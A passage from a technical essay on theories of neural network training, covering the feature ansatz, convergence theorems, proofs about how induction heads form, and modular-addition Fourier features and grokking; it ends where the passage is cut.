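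In her best example, she and her co-authors trained text classifiers from different random seeds and found that they fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that each run had become trapped in one region of the loss surface. But the finished classifiers were equally consistent with one cluster being made up of slower runs that would eventually have joined the other. Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, supported the first explanation, because classifiers near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on.

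Neel Nanda, a co-author of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, said in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP that the field is "to a first order" entirely about the final network. He said its core question is whether one can take a single checkpoint and understand it, even at great effort. He thinks understanding the final network often leads to understanding training. When he studied grokking, he first worked out the algorithm in the finished network, and then what had happened during training "just fell out". He granted that understanding some things might require knowing the training history, and gave vestigial organs as an example. He knew of no concrete case at the time, but said he would be very surprised if there were none.

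*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper that calls for more study of training, discusses neurons that respond to a single output class. Researchers once hoped these neurons would make networks easy to interpret, but work from 2023 showed that they are a remnant of early training. The paper also presents induction heads as a success for the study of training, because researchers confirmed the heads' link to the model's behaviour throughout training and in different settings.

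Saphra and Nanda disagree less than their slogans suggest. Saphra accepts that one can learn simple things from a finished model, such as which neurons respond to which properties, and Nanda accepts that training can explain vestigial features, which are left over from an earlier stage. The final weights determine what an attention head does on given inputs, but explaining why the head exists also requires evidence from training. Identifying a vestigial feature can require both kinds of evidence. Ablating one should make little difference to the final model, but so can ablating a useful component if others compensate for its loss. Earlier checkpoints could help to tell these cases apart, because ablating a vestigial feature should do more damage there.

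How common vestigial features should be depends partly on the assumed strength of regularisation. In Varma and colleagues' main experiments, weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step. A weight that no longer receives gradient would halve about every 700 steps, so vestigial features should soon vanish. If the decay per step were a hundred times weaker, halving would take about 70,000 steps, and a vestigial feature could easily survive to the end of training.

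Saphra proposes repeating any analysis of a finished model on several earlier checkpoints, which takes little extra effort when they are available. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes comparisons between checkpoints as a relatively new tool in mechanistic interpretability, although related work on the order in which networks learn things goes back more than a decade. Such a comparison can refute the claim that a structure is useful, for example if the structure appears only after the improvement it is supposed to explain. Confirming the claim is harder, because a structure and an improvement that appear at the same time may have a common cause. Saphra says that causal claims require interventions, and that claims based on observing training may need experiments to confirm them.

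## Theorems about what training produces

The Neural Feature Ansatz started as a pattern that researchers noticed in trained networks, with no theorem behind it. Let $h(x)$ be the vector that a layer receives on input $x$, and let $W$ be the matrix of weights that multiplies it. For any direction $u$ of length one, $u^{\top}W^{\top}Wu=\lVert Wu\rVert^2$ measures how strongly the layer amplifies that direction. A different matrix, the average gradient outer product (AGOP), measures how strongly the network's output depends on it:

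$$\mathrm{AGOP}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\nabla_hf_i)(\nabla_hf_i)^{\top}.$$

Here $\nabla_hf_i$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's input on training example $i$. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that after training, for some power $s>0$,

$$W^{\top}W\propto\mathrm{AGOP}^{s}.$$

If so, a layer amplifies most the directions to which the output is most sensitive.

The evidence for the ansatz is empirical. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, report that earlier work confirmed it in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* calls it "heuristic and inexact", but often strikingly accurate about the directions that a first layer amplifies most. The ansatz doesn't specify which power to use or how close to proportional the two matrices must be,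 so it isn't a conjecture in the strict sense.

The right power $s$ depends on the architecture. For a network with two weights in a row, $f(x)=w_2w_1x$, the gradient of the output with respect to $x$ is $w_2w_1$, so the AGOP is $w_1^2w_2^2$. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the difference $w_1^2-w_2^2$ stays constant without weight decay and shrinks to zero with it. With weight decay, the AGOP at convergence is therefore $w_1^4$, and $(w_1^4)^s$ matches $w_1^2$ for every $w_1$ only if $s=\tfrac12$. The same reasoning gives $s=1/L$ for $L$ linear layers. With one linear layer, $s=1$ and the two sides are equal for any weights, so the ansatz carries no information about training.

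### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the ansatz with an equation that a layer must satisfy once training has converged. The training loss is the average of the per-example losses $\ell_i$ plus weight decay, which contributes $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$ for this layer's weight matrix $W$. Here $h_i$ is the layer's input on example $i$, and $\delta_i$ is the gradient of $\ell_i$ with respect to the layer's output $Wh_i$.

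1. At a critical point the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\lambda W+\frac1n\sum_i\delta_ih_i^{\top}=0.$$

2. Multiply from the left by $W^{\top}$:

$$\lambda W^{\top}W+\frac1n\sum_iW^{\top}\delta_i\,h_i^{\top}=0.$$

3. By the chain rule, $W^{\top}\delta_i$ is $\nabla_h\ell_i$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, counting only the route through $W$.
4. Substitute this and divide by $\lambda$:

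$$W^{\top}W=-\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i(\nabla_h\ell_i)\,h_i^{\top}.$$

This derived result requires only that the network uses $W$ solely to multiply activations, that the weight decay is nonzero, and that the gradient is zero. It holds for any data and any choice of the rest of the architecture.

A network with a single weight, $f=wh$, illustrates the equation. With one training example, $h=y=1$, a loss of $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the gradient is $(w-1)+0.1w$, which is zero at $w=1/1.1\approx0.909$. At this weight, the left side of the equation, $w^2$, equals the right side, $10w(1-w)$.

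| $w$ | Left side | Right side | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | −0.45 |
| 0.909 | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

At $w=1$ the network fits its example perfectly, but the equation fails because weight decay is still shrinking the weight. At $w=0$ the equation holds although the gradient is not zero. The equation is therefore necessary for convergence but not sufficient. Step 2 loses information because multiplying by $W^{\top}$ can turn a nonzero gradient into zero. In general, the left side minus the right side equals $W^{\top}$ times the gradient, divided by $\lambda$.

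The theorem also doesn't determine which critical point training reaches. A network that has memorised its training set and one that has learned the general rule both satisfy the equation if they have converged. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which rescales the gradient but applies weight decay separately. AdamW may not converge to a critical point of this loss, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover those models.

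### Tests on image classifiers and kernel machines

Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a weight decay of 0.0001, until the networks fitted the training data. They then correlated the two sides of the equation in each layer. At convergence, this correlation was generally higher than the corresponding one for the ansatz.

The equation is proved, so this experiment tests only whether ordinary training gets close enough to a critical point. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was low for most of training and rose sharply towards the end. This is unsurprising, because the formula for the mismatch divides the remaining gradient by $\lambda=0.0001$, which multiplies it by 10,000. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how features develop, as the paper acknowledges.

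One can also use either formula to learn features without a neural network. A kernel method predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. A Recursive Feature Machine alternates between fitting such a predictor and updating a matrix that determines which directions count towards similarity. The original version updates the matrix with the ansatz, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues substituted their equation. Across 120 tabular datasets, average test accuracy was 85.2% with the equation, 85.1% with the ansatz and 83.7% with no feature learning. Both versions also picked out the relevant inputs in parity problems and learned to add modulo 61 after a delay that resembles grokking.

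The similar results have a partial explanation. For a common class of kernels, the paper proves that both updates are weighted sums of the same matrices, one for each pair of training examples, and differ only in the weights. If the two sets of weights are roughly proportional, the ansatz approximates the theorem. For addition modulo 61, a line through the origin fitted the relation between the two sets with an $R^2$ of 0.987. This is a good heuristic argument for why the ansatz usually works, but it isn't a proof, because the proportionality was observed on one task and the calculation concerns kernel machines.

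### A network for which the ansatz fails

The same paper constructs a case in which the ansatz is provably wrong. The network has four inputs and at least seven neurons, and it computes $\sum_ja_j(w_j\cdot x)^2$. The target is

$$\tau x_1x_2+x_3x_4,$$

with $\tau$ small. Nearly every training example is the same input, $(1,1,0,0)$. In the remaining small fraction $p$ of examples, each input is 0, 1 or 2 at random.

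The AGOP is an average over the data, so the common input dominates it. The gradient of the target there is $(\tau,\tau,0,0)$, which has no component along $x_3$ or $x_4$. But the network must also learn $x_3x_4$ to fit the rare examples, and weight decay makes it use the smallest weights that fit the data. A term with a small coefficient needs only small weights, so most of $W^{\top}W$ comes from the weights on $x_3$ and $x_4$, even though these coordinates contribute little to the AGOP.

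Boix-Adsera and colleagues prove that for any power $s$, suitable choices of $p$, $\tau$ and $\lambda$ make the correlation between the two sides of the ansatz arbitrarily close to zero at every set of weights that minimises the loss. (The example weights in the printed proof compute the target only if four of the coefficients are halved, but this correction doesn't affect the rest of the argument.) After they trained such a network for a million steps with $\tau=0.02$, the cosine similarity with $W^{\top}W$ was 0.994 for the theorem's matrix and below 0.068 for the AGOP.

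The example uses data chosen to make the ansatz fail, so it doesn't show how often the ansatz fails in practice. It does show that the ansatz doesn't hold for all data, and it gives a reason to check whether the inputs that dominate the average are also the ones that determine the weights.

### A proof that follows the weights

Theorists have to follow the weights from where they start to learn which circuit a network ends up with. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) did this for induction heads in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*. Their proof follows training until the loss is close to its minimum, whereas the results by Bietti and colleagues and in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* cover only two or three gradient steps.

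Each training sequence comes from its own Markov chain, a table $\pi$ that gives the probability of each token given the one before it. The last token of the sequence is random, and the model has to predict what would follow it. Because the table is new for each sequence, the model can only find earlier occurrences of that token and average over what came next, which is what an induction head does. The theorem also covers sequences in which a token depends on an earlier position other than the one just before it, called its parent, as long as the pattern of parents is the same in every sequence.

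The simplified transformer has two trainable matrices. Each entry of $A^{(1)}$ determines how much one position attends to another in the first layer. $A^{(2)}$ determines how strongly the second layer matches the last token with the tokens that the first layer fetched. Training starts from $A^{(1)}=0$ and $A^{(2)}=\beta_0I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta_0$ is small.

The crucial step of the proof is a formula for the gradient. Gradient descent at first raises entry $(i,j)$ of $A^{(1)}$, relative to the rest of its row, in proportion to

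$$g_{ij}=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'}\frac{\pi(s'\mid s)}{\mu_\pi(s')}\,P(s_j=s,\;s_i=s')\Big]-1,$$

where $\mu_\pi(s')$ is the long-run frequency of token $s'$. When $j$ is the parent of $i$, this equals a form of the mutual information between the two tokens, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. For any other position it is smaller. The reason is the data processing inequality: a token related to $s_i$ only through the parent can't reveal more about $s_i$ than the parent does. The parent's entry therefore grows fastest, and the proof shows that it keeps its lead until the first layer attends almost entirely to the parent.

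Suppose there are two tokens. Half the sequences repeat the previous token with probability 0.9, and the other half switch with probability 0.9. The formula gives 0.64 for the previous position, 0 for two positions back, 0.41 for three back, and 0 for the current position, which the head may also attend to. But if every sequence came from the repeating chain, the current position would get 0.8 and the previous one 0.64, so the first training steps would favour the wrong entry. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the transition probabilities, averaged over all the chains, are uniform.

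The starting value of $A^{(2)}$ also matters. If it were zero, the second layer would not use what the first layer retrieved, and $A^{(1)}$ would receive no gradient. This is the problem of structures that give no partial credit. The theorem avoids it by assuming that a weak version of the second half of the circuit is present from the start.

For long enough sequences of length $T$, suitable learning rates and numbers of steps exist such that the first layer ends with at least $1-O(1/T)$ of its attention on each parent. The result is a bound on attention for a previous-token head that training has yet to produce. Its premises are a long way from ordinary training:

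| | In the theorem | In an ordinary language model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | each token depends on one earlier token, every transition has some minimum probability, and sequences are very long compared with the vocabulary | a token can depend on many earlier ones, and the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens |
| Architecture | two attention layers with one head each, no MLPs, and most weights fixed | many heads, MLPs and normalisation, with all weights trainable |
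| Starting weights | zero in the first layer, a small multiple of the identity in the second | random |
| Loss | exact average over unlimited data | average over a batch of examples |
| Schedule | the first layer trains alone, then the second | everything trains at once |

Nichani and colleagues took one of these premises from an experiment. They trained a less restricted two-layer model, saw that only one block of each weight matrix grew, and then fixed the other blocks for the proof. The theorem therefore explains which entries grow within that block, but not why the other blocks stay small.

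When tokens have several parents, the paper gives explicit weights that solve the task with one first-layer head per parent. Trained networks converged to this solution, but the paper leaves the proof open. Identical heads would all receive the same gradient, so a proof has to show how the heads come to specialise.

*Selective Induction Heads* (2025) studies a harder task in which the distance to the relevant token changes with the context, so the model must work out the distance before it can copy. The paper constructs a three-layer transformer that does this and proves that its mechanism converges to the maximum likelihood solution. The paper also finds experimentally that trained transformers learn the mechanism. Like the path expansion, the theorem describes what certain weights compute, and it does not establish whether gradient descent finds them.

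### Marking the unproved premise

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, a preprint by an independent researcher, attempts a theory of ordinary training, noise included. It concerns circuits whose $K$ parts are worthless until all of them are in place. The rate at which such a circuit forms is proportional to

$$e^{-\beta K},$$

so every extra part multiplies the expected wait by $e^{\beta}$. The derivation mostly consists of multiplying probabilities. If each part lines up by chance in a tenth of attempts, three line up together in one attempt in a thousand.

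Dong sorts the paper's claims into proved, conditional and measured, and states three assumptions behind the formula:

1. Training behaves like a random diffusion, and it is "mixing", which roughly means that it wanders widely enough before the circuit forms to forget where it began.
2. The parts must line up simultaneously, with no credit for partial progress.
3. The parts line up independently of one another.

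Dong singles out mixing as unproved for transformers and flags it each time the argument uses it. This is more than most papers do, and it lets theorists see exactly what to prove. But Dong goes too far in claiming that a proof of mixing would turn every proposition into an unconditional theorem. The formula would still depend on the other two assumptions, one of which, independence, Dong describes as an idealisation that fails when parts compete for capacity.

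The second assumption is also less secure than the paper suggests. Dong says it holds exactly for an artificial parity task, but Barak and colleagues show that when a network learns parities, its weights can make steady progress while its accuracy stays at chance.

Dong, who knows their result, uses waiting times to test whether a circuit forms by luck or by steady progress. If it forms by luck, the wait should be memoryless, meaning that a network that has already waited a long time is no closer to success. A memoryless wait has a shape parameter of 1. Across 60 random seeds per setting, the shape parameter fell from about 220 in the easiest setting to between 1.2 and 1.3 in the two hardest. Dong presents this as a test that the mixing assumption could have failed, not as proof of the assumption.

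A further experiment varied how many parts of a circuit were already built, with three parts missing each time. Circuits of three, four and five parts took a median of 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps to form. That fits the claim that only the missing parts matter, although the confidence intervals are wide and all include the range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps. The exponential form has little direct support, because Dong measured the effect of $K$ directly only from 2 to 4, where a straight line fits slightly better.

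Some of the experiments went wrong in an instructive way. In one task the right answer was the sum of the previous $K$ tokens. Subtracting one sum from the next gives

$$s_t=2s_{t-1}-s_{t-K-1},$$

which needs only two earlier tokens however large $K$ is. Dong tested the networks at positions where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, and found that they had learned the true sum for $K=2$ and the shortcut from $K=3$ upwards. Dong withdrew the estimate of $\beta$ from this task, though a later comparison in the paper still relies on it.

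The paper also contains a theorem whose conclusions mostly don't require mixing. In a simplified attention model, once other skills take up too many heads, the network can no longer form a new circuit, and the loss doesn't reveal this. The proof assumes the model has perfect information about which task it is performing, and Dong says the theorem fails without this assumption. Dong had also assumed that skills take up heads at a constant rate, but measurements showed the rate falling about fifteenfold. Dong therefore withdrew the constant-rate clause and the prediction that depended on it. The other clauses still hold because their proofs don't assume a constant rate.

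According to the theorem, the damage is in where heads attend, so resetting only the query and key weights should repair it. This prediction held in Pythia-70M, a small open language model, where resetting those weights restored the ability to learn an induction circuit in all six runs, while resetting the value weights never did.

### What a theory of training can explain so far

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, two of whose authors worked on the convergence theorem, argues that results of these kinds are starting to form a "learning mechanics", named by analogy with physics. The theory would predict averages and other coarse quantities accurately, without aiming for worst-case guarantees. In that respect it is closer to ARC's estimates than to compact proofs.

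The paper's clearest successes are in simplified networks. For deep linear networks with suitable data and starting weights, theorists can solve gradient flow exactly and show that the network learns the strongest input-output correlations first. For networks of infinite width, the scale of the final layer's weights determines whether the internal features barely change during training or the network learns new ones. Practitioners can use this analysis to choose a learning rate on a small model and keep it for a much larger one.

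Theory also explains part of what happens in realistic networks. For a loss of $\tfrac12ax^2$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $x$ to $(1-\eta a)x$, so repeated steps make $|x|$ grow without limit if the curvature $a$ exceeds $2/\eta$. When researchers train real networks on the full dataset at every step, the largest curvature typically climbs to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. Theorists can explain quantitatively why it stops climbing, but they have no comparable explanation of why it climbs in realistic networks. Similarly, the test loss of large models falls as a power law in data, compute and model size, but no theory reliably predicts the exponents in advance.

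The paper answers several objections to the project, including that researchers have sought a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. It replies that the phenomena worth explaining are recent, that experiments are now cheap, and that other sciences also took decades. These are reasons to keep trying, but they are hardly evidence that the project will succeed.

A harder objection is that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with language models. The paper concedes that building up to language models will be "a heavy lift" and offers partial theories in the meantime, such as the rules for learning rates. This limitation is more serious for interpretability, because explaining why a model contains a certain circuit requires a theory of how that circuit forms, while a rule for setting learning rates can be useful without any account of what the network computes.

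Others object that the field's real need is a theory of data. The paper agrees that the field needs one and lists it among its open problems. The induction-head theorem supports the objection, since changing the mixture of Markov chains alone changed which entry of the attention matrix grew first. Nobody can yet check whether assumptions like these about the data hold for English text.

The paper argues that breakthroughs in the theory will more likely come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that human oversight of AI will require a theory people can follow. This is its reply to the objection that AI will work out the theory before people do. It also argues that people who care only about a model's high-level behaviour still need several levels of study. It compares learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and goals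 to psychology.

Under this division of labour, theorists would also examine interpretability researchers' assumptions, such as that features are directions and that circuits occupy identifiable parts of a network. Another of the paper's open problems is to define a feature formally. Interpretability researchers give theorists specific phenomena to explain, such as induction heads and the Fourier features that networks learn for modular arithmetic.

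## Modular addition: which parts are proved

Researchers have completed most of the steps from observation to theorem for addition modulo a prime number $p$, the task on which networks learn those Fourier features. The steps come from different papers, each of which simplifies the network or its training in its own way, so we have to check whether the results can be combined.

### Adding with cosines

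The numbers $0$ to $p-1$ can sit at evenly spaced points on a circle, with $x$ at the angle $\omega x$, where $\omega=2\pi k/p$ and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. Adding $y$ turns the point through $\omega y$, and a sum that passes $p-1$ wraps around automatically. A network can then give each possible answer $j$ the score $\cos(\omega(x+y-j))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer.

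Let $p=7$, $x=3$ and $y=5$, so the right answer is 1. With $k=1$, the answer 1 scores 1 and its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.62, a margin of only 0.38. The same neighbours score −0.22 with $k=2$ and −0.90 with $k=3$. Adding the scores for all three frequencies gives the right answer a total of 3 and every wrong answer −0.5.

A layer adds up its weighted inputs, but the formula for the cosine of a sum needs products such as $\cos(\omega x)\cos(\omega y)$. The activation function can supply these products. For example, a neuron that squares its input $A+B$ outputs $(A+B)^2$, which contains the term $2AB$.

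Nanda and colleagues (2023) found this use of cosines by reverse-engineering a small trained transformer in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. In the same year, Zhong and colleagues described a second algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. The first algorithm, the "clock", adds the two angles. The second, the "pizza", averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point halfway between them in direction, at a distance of $|\cos(\omega(x-y)/2)|$ from the centre. This distance is close to zero when the two points are nearly opposite. For $p=23$ and two numbers 11 apart, it is 0.07 with $k=1$ but 0.99 with $k=2$, so a second frequency can give a strong signal where the first is weak. Finding Fourier features in a network therefore doesn't show which algorithm the network uses.

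### Why a neuron should settle on one frequency

Several theorems about this task rest on the same calculation. When a neuron squares its input, its contribution to the correct answer's score involves the product of two input weights and one output weight. Averaged over all pairs of numbers, different frequencies don't add to one another's contributions, so each contributes in proportion to the cube of the length of the neuron's weights at that frequency. With the total length fixed at 1, a neuron contributes 1 if all its weight is at one frequency, and $2\times(1/\sqrt2)^3\approx0.71$ if the weight is split evenly between two.

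*Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization* (Morwani et al., 2023) proved that Fourier features give the right answer the largest lead for a given size of network. The proof measures size by an unusual penalty, the $\ell_{2,3}$ norm, which is based on the sum of the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. Doubling a squaring neuron's weights multiplies both its output and its contribution to this sum by eight, so large neurons have no advantage. Under ordinary weight decay, the neuron's penalty would only quadruple, which favours a few large neurons. The theorem identifies the best weights but does not show whether training finds them.

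*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial link between training with the usual cross-entropy loss and increasing the right answer's average lead over all the answers. While the weights are tiny, the loss is approximately a constant minus this lead, so the first steps of training increase it. The approximation becomes inaccurate as the weights grow.

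Yuandong Tian's *Composing Global Optimizers to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (2024) also analyzes the training dynamics. With a modified squared loss, the problem splits into one part per frequency. Each part depends on sums over all the neurons, which measure how strongly input frequencies $k_1$ and $k_2$ feed output frequency $k$. By dropping some terms of the loss and taking infinitely many neurons, Tian derived heuristically that the sum tends to 1 when all three frequencies match and to 0 otherwise. This doesn't determine what individual neurons do, since a sum can be zero because the neurons cancel. In 2025 Wang and Wang analyzed the infinite-width case rigorously, under a symmetry constraint, by treating the neurons as a continuous distribution.

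Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, studied the order in which the frequencies appear. Their algorithm approximates gradient flow from tiny starting weights. Neurons near zero turn towards the direction that would best reduce the remaining error, until one grows large enough to become active. The active neurons then minimise the loss together, and the process repeats. In their version of modular addition, the code for each number is a shifted copy of one fixed pattern. They conclude that a squaring network learns the pattern's frequencies from strongest to weakest. In an experiment with $p=20$, 18 neurons and a pattern made of three cosines with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5, ordinary gradient descent learned the frequencies in this order, and the algorithm tracked it closely.

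The proof has gaps. It assumes that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once, and Kunin and colleagues prove the match between the algorithm and gradient flow only for a much simpler, linear kind of network. They also state a theorem that the strongest frequency is the only local maximum for a neuron that is still near zero, which seems to be wrong. For example, a neuron that sits entirely on the cosine with coefficient 5 is at a local maximum, even though the cosine with coefficient 10 would give it eight times the value. If the neuron shifts a tenth of its length onto the stronger cosine, it loses 1.5% of its present value and gains only 0.8%. The predicted order can still hold, provided that some neurons start close enough to the stronger frequency. In the usual set-up, where each number has its own input, all frequencies are equally strong, so the theorem predicts no order.

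A later result in Tian's *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) agrees with that small calculation. The paper defines an energy function that each hidden neuron climbs while the neurons are still learning independently. For modular addition with an odd modulus, squaring neurons of fixed length, and all possible pairs as data, the function's local maxima are exactly the single frequencies. These maxima are equally high and separate from one another. The theorem lists everything a neuron can settle on, but it doesn't determine which frequency a given neuron will reach.

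### What the trained networks look like

He and colleagues take up that question for individual neurons, after first describing what training produces. Their network has one hidden layer, no biases and 512 ReLU neurons, and it adds modulo 23. They mostly trained it on all 529 pairs. For each neuron, the weight on input $j$ and the weight on output $j$ followed

$$\theta[j]=\alpha\cos(\omega j+\phi),\qquad \xi[j]=\beta\cos(\omega j+\psi),$$

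with a single frequency shared by both layers. This was true of all 512 neurons, which together covered all 11 possible frequencies.

The output phase was always twice the input phase, $\psi=2\phi$, so each neuron's output weights peak at $-2\phi/\omega$. The neuron also responds most strongly to sums $x+y$ near this value. Among neurons with the same frequency, the phases were spread evenly around the circle and the magnitudes were similar.

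He and colleagues then replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square, the fourth power or the exponential, but fell to about 4%, chance level, with $x$ or $x^3$. When the phases are spread evenly, the linear part of ReLU cancels, leaving only the absolute-value part, an even function much like a square.

They use this result to justify analysing squaring neurons instead of ReLU. The justification is good for the finished network but weak for training. He et al. report that networks trained with squaring neurons are often unstable, because a few well-placed neurons outgrow the rest.

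### How the neurons combine

With squaring neurons and doubled phases, one neuron's contribution to the score of answer $j$ is proportional to

$$\cos^2\!\big(\tfrac{\omega(x-y)}2\big)\Big[\cos\big(\omega(x+y-j)\big)+2\cos(\omega j+2\phi)+\cos\big(\omega(x+y+j)+4\phi\big)\Big].$$

The first term in the bracket is the wanted signal, and the other two depend on the neuron's phase. These two terms vanish from the total if, within each frequency, the points at angles $2\phi$ average to the centre of the circle and the points at angles $4\phi$ do too. (The printed condition puts the sum inside an exponential, which can never be zero, but the proof uses the correct version.) Three neurons with phases of 0°, 60° and 120° are enough for each frequency, so 33 neurons could replace the 512.

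Suppose also that every frequency has the same number of neurons, $N$, and that all neurons have the same overall strength, $a$. He and colleagues prove that the score is then

$$\frac{aN}{2}\Big(-1+\frac p2\,[\,j=x+y\,]+\frac p4\,[\,j=2x\,]+\frac p4\,[\,j=2y\,]\Big),$$

where a square bracket equals 1 if the equation holds modulo $p$ and 0 otherwise. For $3+5$ modulo 7, in units of $aN/2$, the right answer 1 scores 2.5. The answers 6 and 3, which are twice the inputs, score 0.75, and the other four score −1. The right answer always leads by at least $aNp/8$, so the network's confidence approaches 100% as the weights grow.

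The false peaks come from the squared cosine in front, a version of the pizza algorithm's weakness. They arise because each neuron in this architecture has to use the same weights for $x$ and $y$. In the networks of Kunin and colleagues, which have separate weights for the two inputs, six neurons per frequency can cancel the false peaks completely.

The theorem also helps explain the losses of hand-built networks with 128 neurons. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and about $7\times10^{-15}$ with all 11. Restricting the phases also raised the loss, but a range of $1.2\pi$ gave a lower loss than a range of $1.6\pi$. Since only $2\phi$ and $4\phi$ matter, phases spread evenly over a range of $\pi$ already satisfy the condition, and $1.2\pi$ is closer to $\pi$ than $1.6\pi$ is.

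This theorem is conditional, and its premises hold approximately for the trained ReLU network. It doesn't guarantee anything about that network's accuracy; such a guarantee would require a compact proof. Some networks trained on this task don't use every frequency. Yip and colleagues' main network used only four, so the formula above doesn't describe it.

### Which frequency wins

A neuron with random starting weights contains a mixture of all the frequencies. To explain how one takes over, He and colleagues track, for each frequency, the input magnitude $\alpha$, the output magnitude $\beta$ and the misalignment $D=2\phi-\psi$. With squaring neurons and tiny weights, the network at first gives all answers nearly equal probability. The neurons then hardly affect one another, and neither do the frequencies within a neuron. For each frequency, gradient flow approximately follows

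$$\dot\alpha=2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \dot\beta=p\,\alpha^2\cos D,\qquad \dot D=-p\Big(4\beta+\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\Big)\sin D.$$

(The paper's main text has a minus sign in the last bracket, but the derivation in its appendix gives the plus.) The third equation pushes the misalignment towards zero, which explains the doubled phase. The first two make a well-aligned frequency grow faster as it gets larger.

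If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ start out equal, these equations conserve $\alpha^2\beta\sin D$. By the time the output magnitude has doubled, $\sin D$ has therefore fallen to a fourteenth of its starting value. A frequency that starts 90° out of alignment is then within about 4° of alignment, so the phases line up while the weights are still small.

He and colleagues next let every neuron start with all frequencies at the same magnitude and with random phases. They prove that the frequency with the smallest initial misalignment stays ahead and, with high probability, soon dominates the others. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

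The theorem covers only frequencies that start with equal magnitudes and differ in phase, and this restriction matters a great deal. With 11 frequencies, the best-aligned one starts 15° out of alignment on average, and the second best 30°. Solving the equations numerically for these two shows that the second would win if it started just 2% larger in both layers. Random starting weights usually differ by much more than that, so size will often determine which frequency wins. This fits the paper's experiments, in which the winner typically started both comparatively large and comparatively well aligned.

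In the same example, the winner also has to grow to about 500 times its starting size before it is ten times as large as the runner-up. The paper's theorem on approximation errors assumes that each neuron starts with just one frequency, and it controls those errors only while the weights stay within a constant factor of their starting size. The result about the winner applies to the simplified equations, which should describe a real network long enough for the winner to pull ahead only if the network's starting weights are extremely small.

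| | Main experiments | Proofs about training |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | ReLU | square |
| Optimiser | AdamW, fixed step size | gradient flow |
| Network | $p=23$, 512 neurons | any odd prime, with the best guarantees when it is large |
| Data | all 529 pairs | all pairs |
| Starting weights | standard random values, normalised | tiny, with one frequency per neuron or all at equal strength |
| Part of training | until the pattern is complete | the beginning |

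He et al. have one result for ReLU. They calculate the gradient for a neuron that already has a single frequency, in the limit $p \to \infty$. If the phases are aligned, the gradient at the neuron's own frequency strengthens the existing pattern without shifting its phase. The gradient also pushes the neuron towards multiples of its frequency, and this push shrinks roughly as $1/r^2$ for the $r$-th multiple. When they state the result, they write that the output weights receive only odd multiples, but both the calculation and the experiment show that this is true of the input weights instead.

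Under the formula in the proof, the input weights are pushed towards three times the neuron's frequency 60% as strongly as towards the frequency itself, despite the $1/r^2$ rate. The leakage stayed small in the experiment, but a calculation at a single point can't explain why. So there is no theorem here about how a ReLU neuron gets from random weights to one frequency, or about which frequency it would be.

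### Whether the account of grokking is proved

The three stages of grokking that He and colleagues also describe are measured, not proved. Their theorems don't involve weight decay or a held-out test set, both of which the experiment needed. They trained on a random 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2.0.

In the first stage the network memorised its training data. Test accuracy still rose to around 70%, because the network treats $x+y$ and $y+x$ identically and about 72% of the test pairs had their mirror image in the training set. It failed completely on the other test pairs, so it had not generalised. Within the training set, it first learned the pairs whose mirror image was also there, and for a while its accuracy on the remaining training pairs dropped to zero.

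In the second stage, the test loss fell sharply while the weights kept growing and each neuron's weaker frequencies faded. In the third, from about step 10,000, the weights shrank and test accuracy rose slowly towards 100%. He and colleagues attribute the second stage to the combined effect of the loss and weight decay, and the third to weight decay alone. This is a reasonable inference from the curves, but switching off weight decay at the start of each stage would test it more directly.

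Tian's 2025 paper proposes a different set of three stages and proves more about them. In the first, the output layer fits the training data using the hidden layer's random features. Tian proves that, for a wide network with random hidden weights, the gradient reaching the hidden layer then settles at a level roughly proportional to the weight decay, so without weight decay it shrinks towards zero. In runs on addition modulo 71, with 40% of the pairs used for training, grokking occurred with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay. In the second stage, the hidden neurons climb the energy function independently, and in the third they interact in ways that push them towards features the network hasn't yet learned. Tian presents this analysis as a foundation for Varma and colleagues' premise that the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to form.

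These theorems rest on different assumptions. The first stage assumes that the hidden weights stay fixed, while the list of local maxima assumes neurons that square their input and, in the form given above, the complete data. Experiments are still needed to check whether a real training run passes from one stage to the next as described. He et al. say that Tian's stages resemble theirs, but in Tian's account the hidden layer has barely changed during memorisation, whereas most neurons in He et al.'s network had already begun to favour one frequency by then. The two studies used different losses and different amounts of data, so each account may be right for its own network.

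No theorem yet covers the whole route from ordinary random weights to a finished ReLU network. The claims stand as follows:

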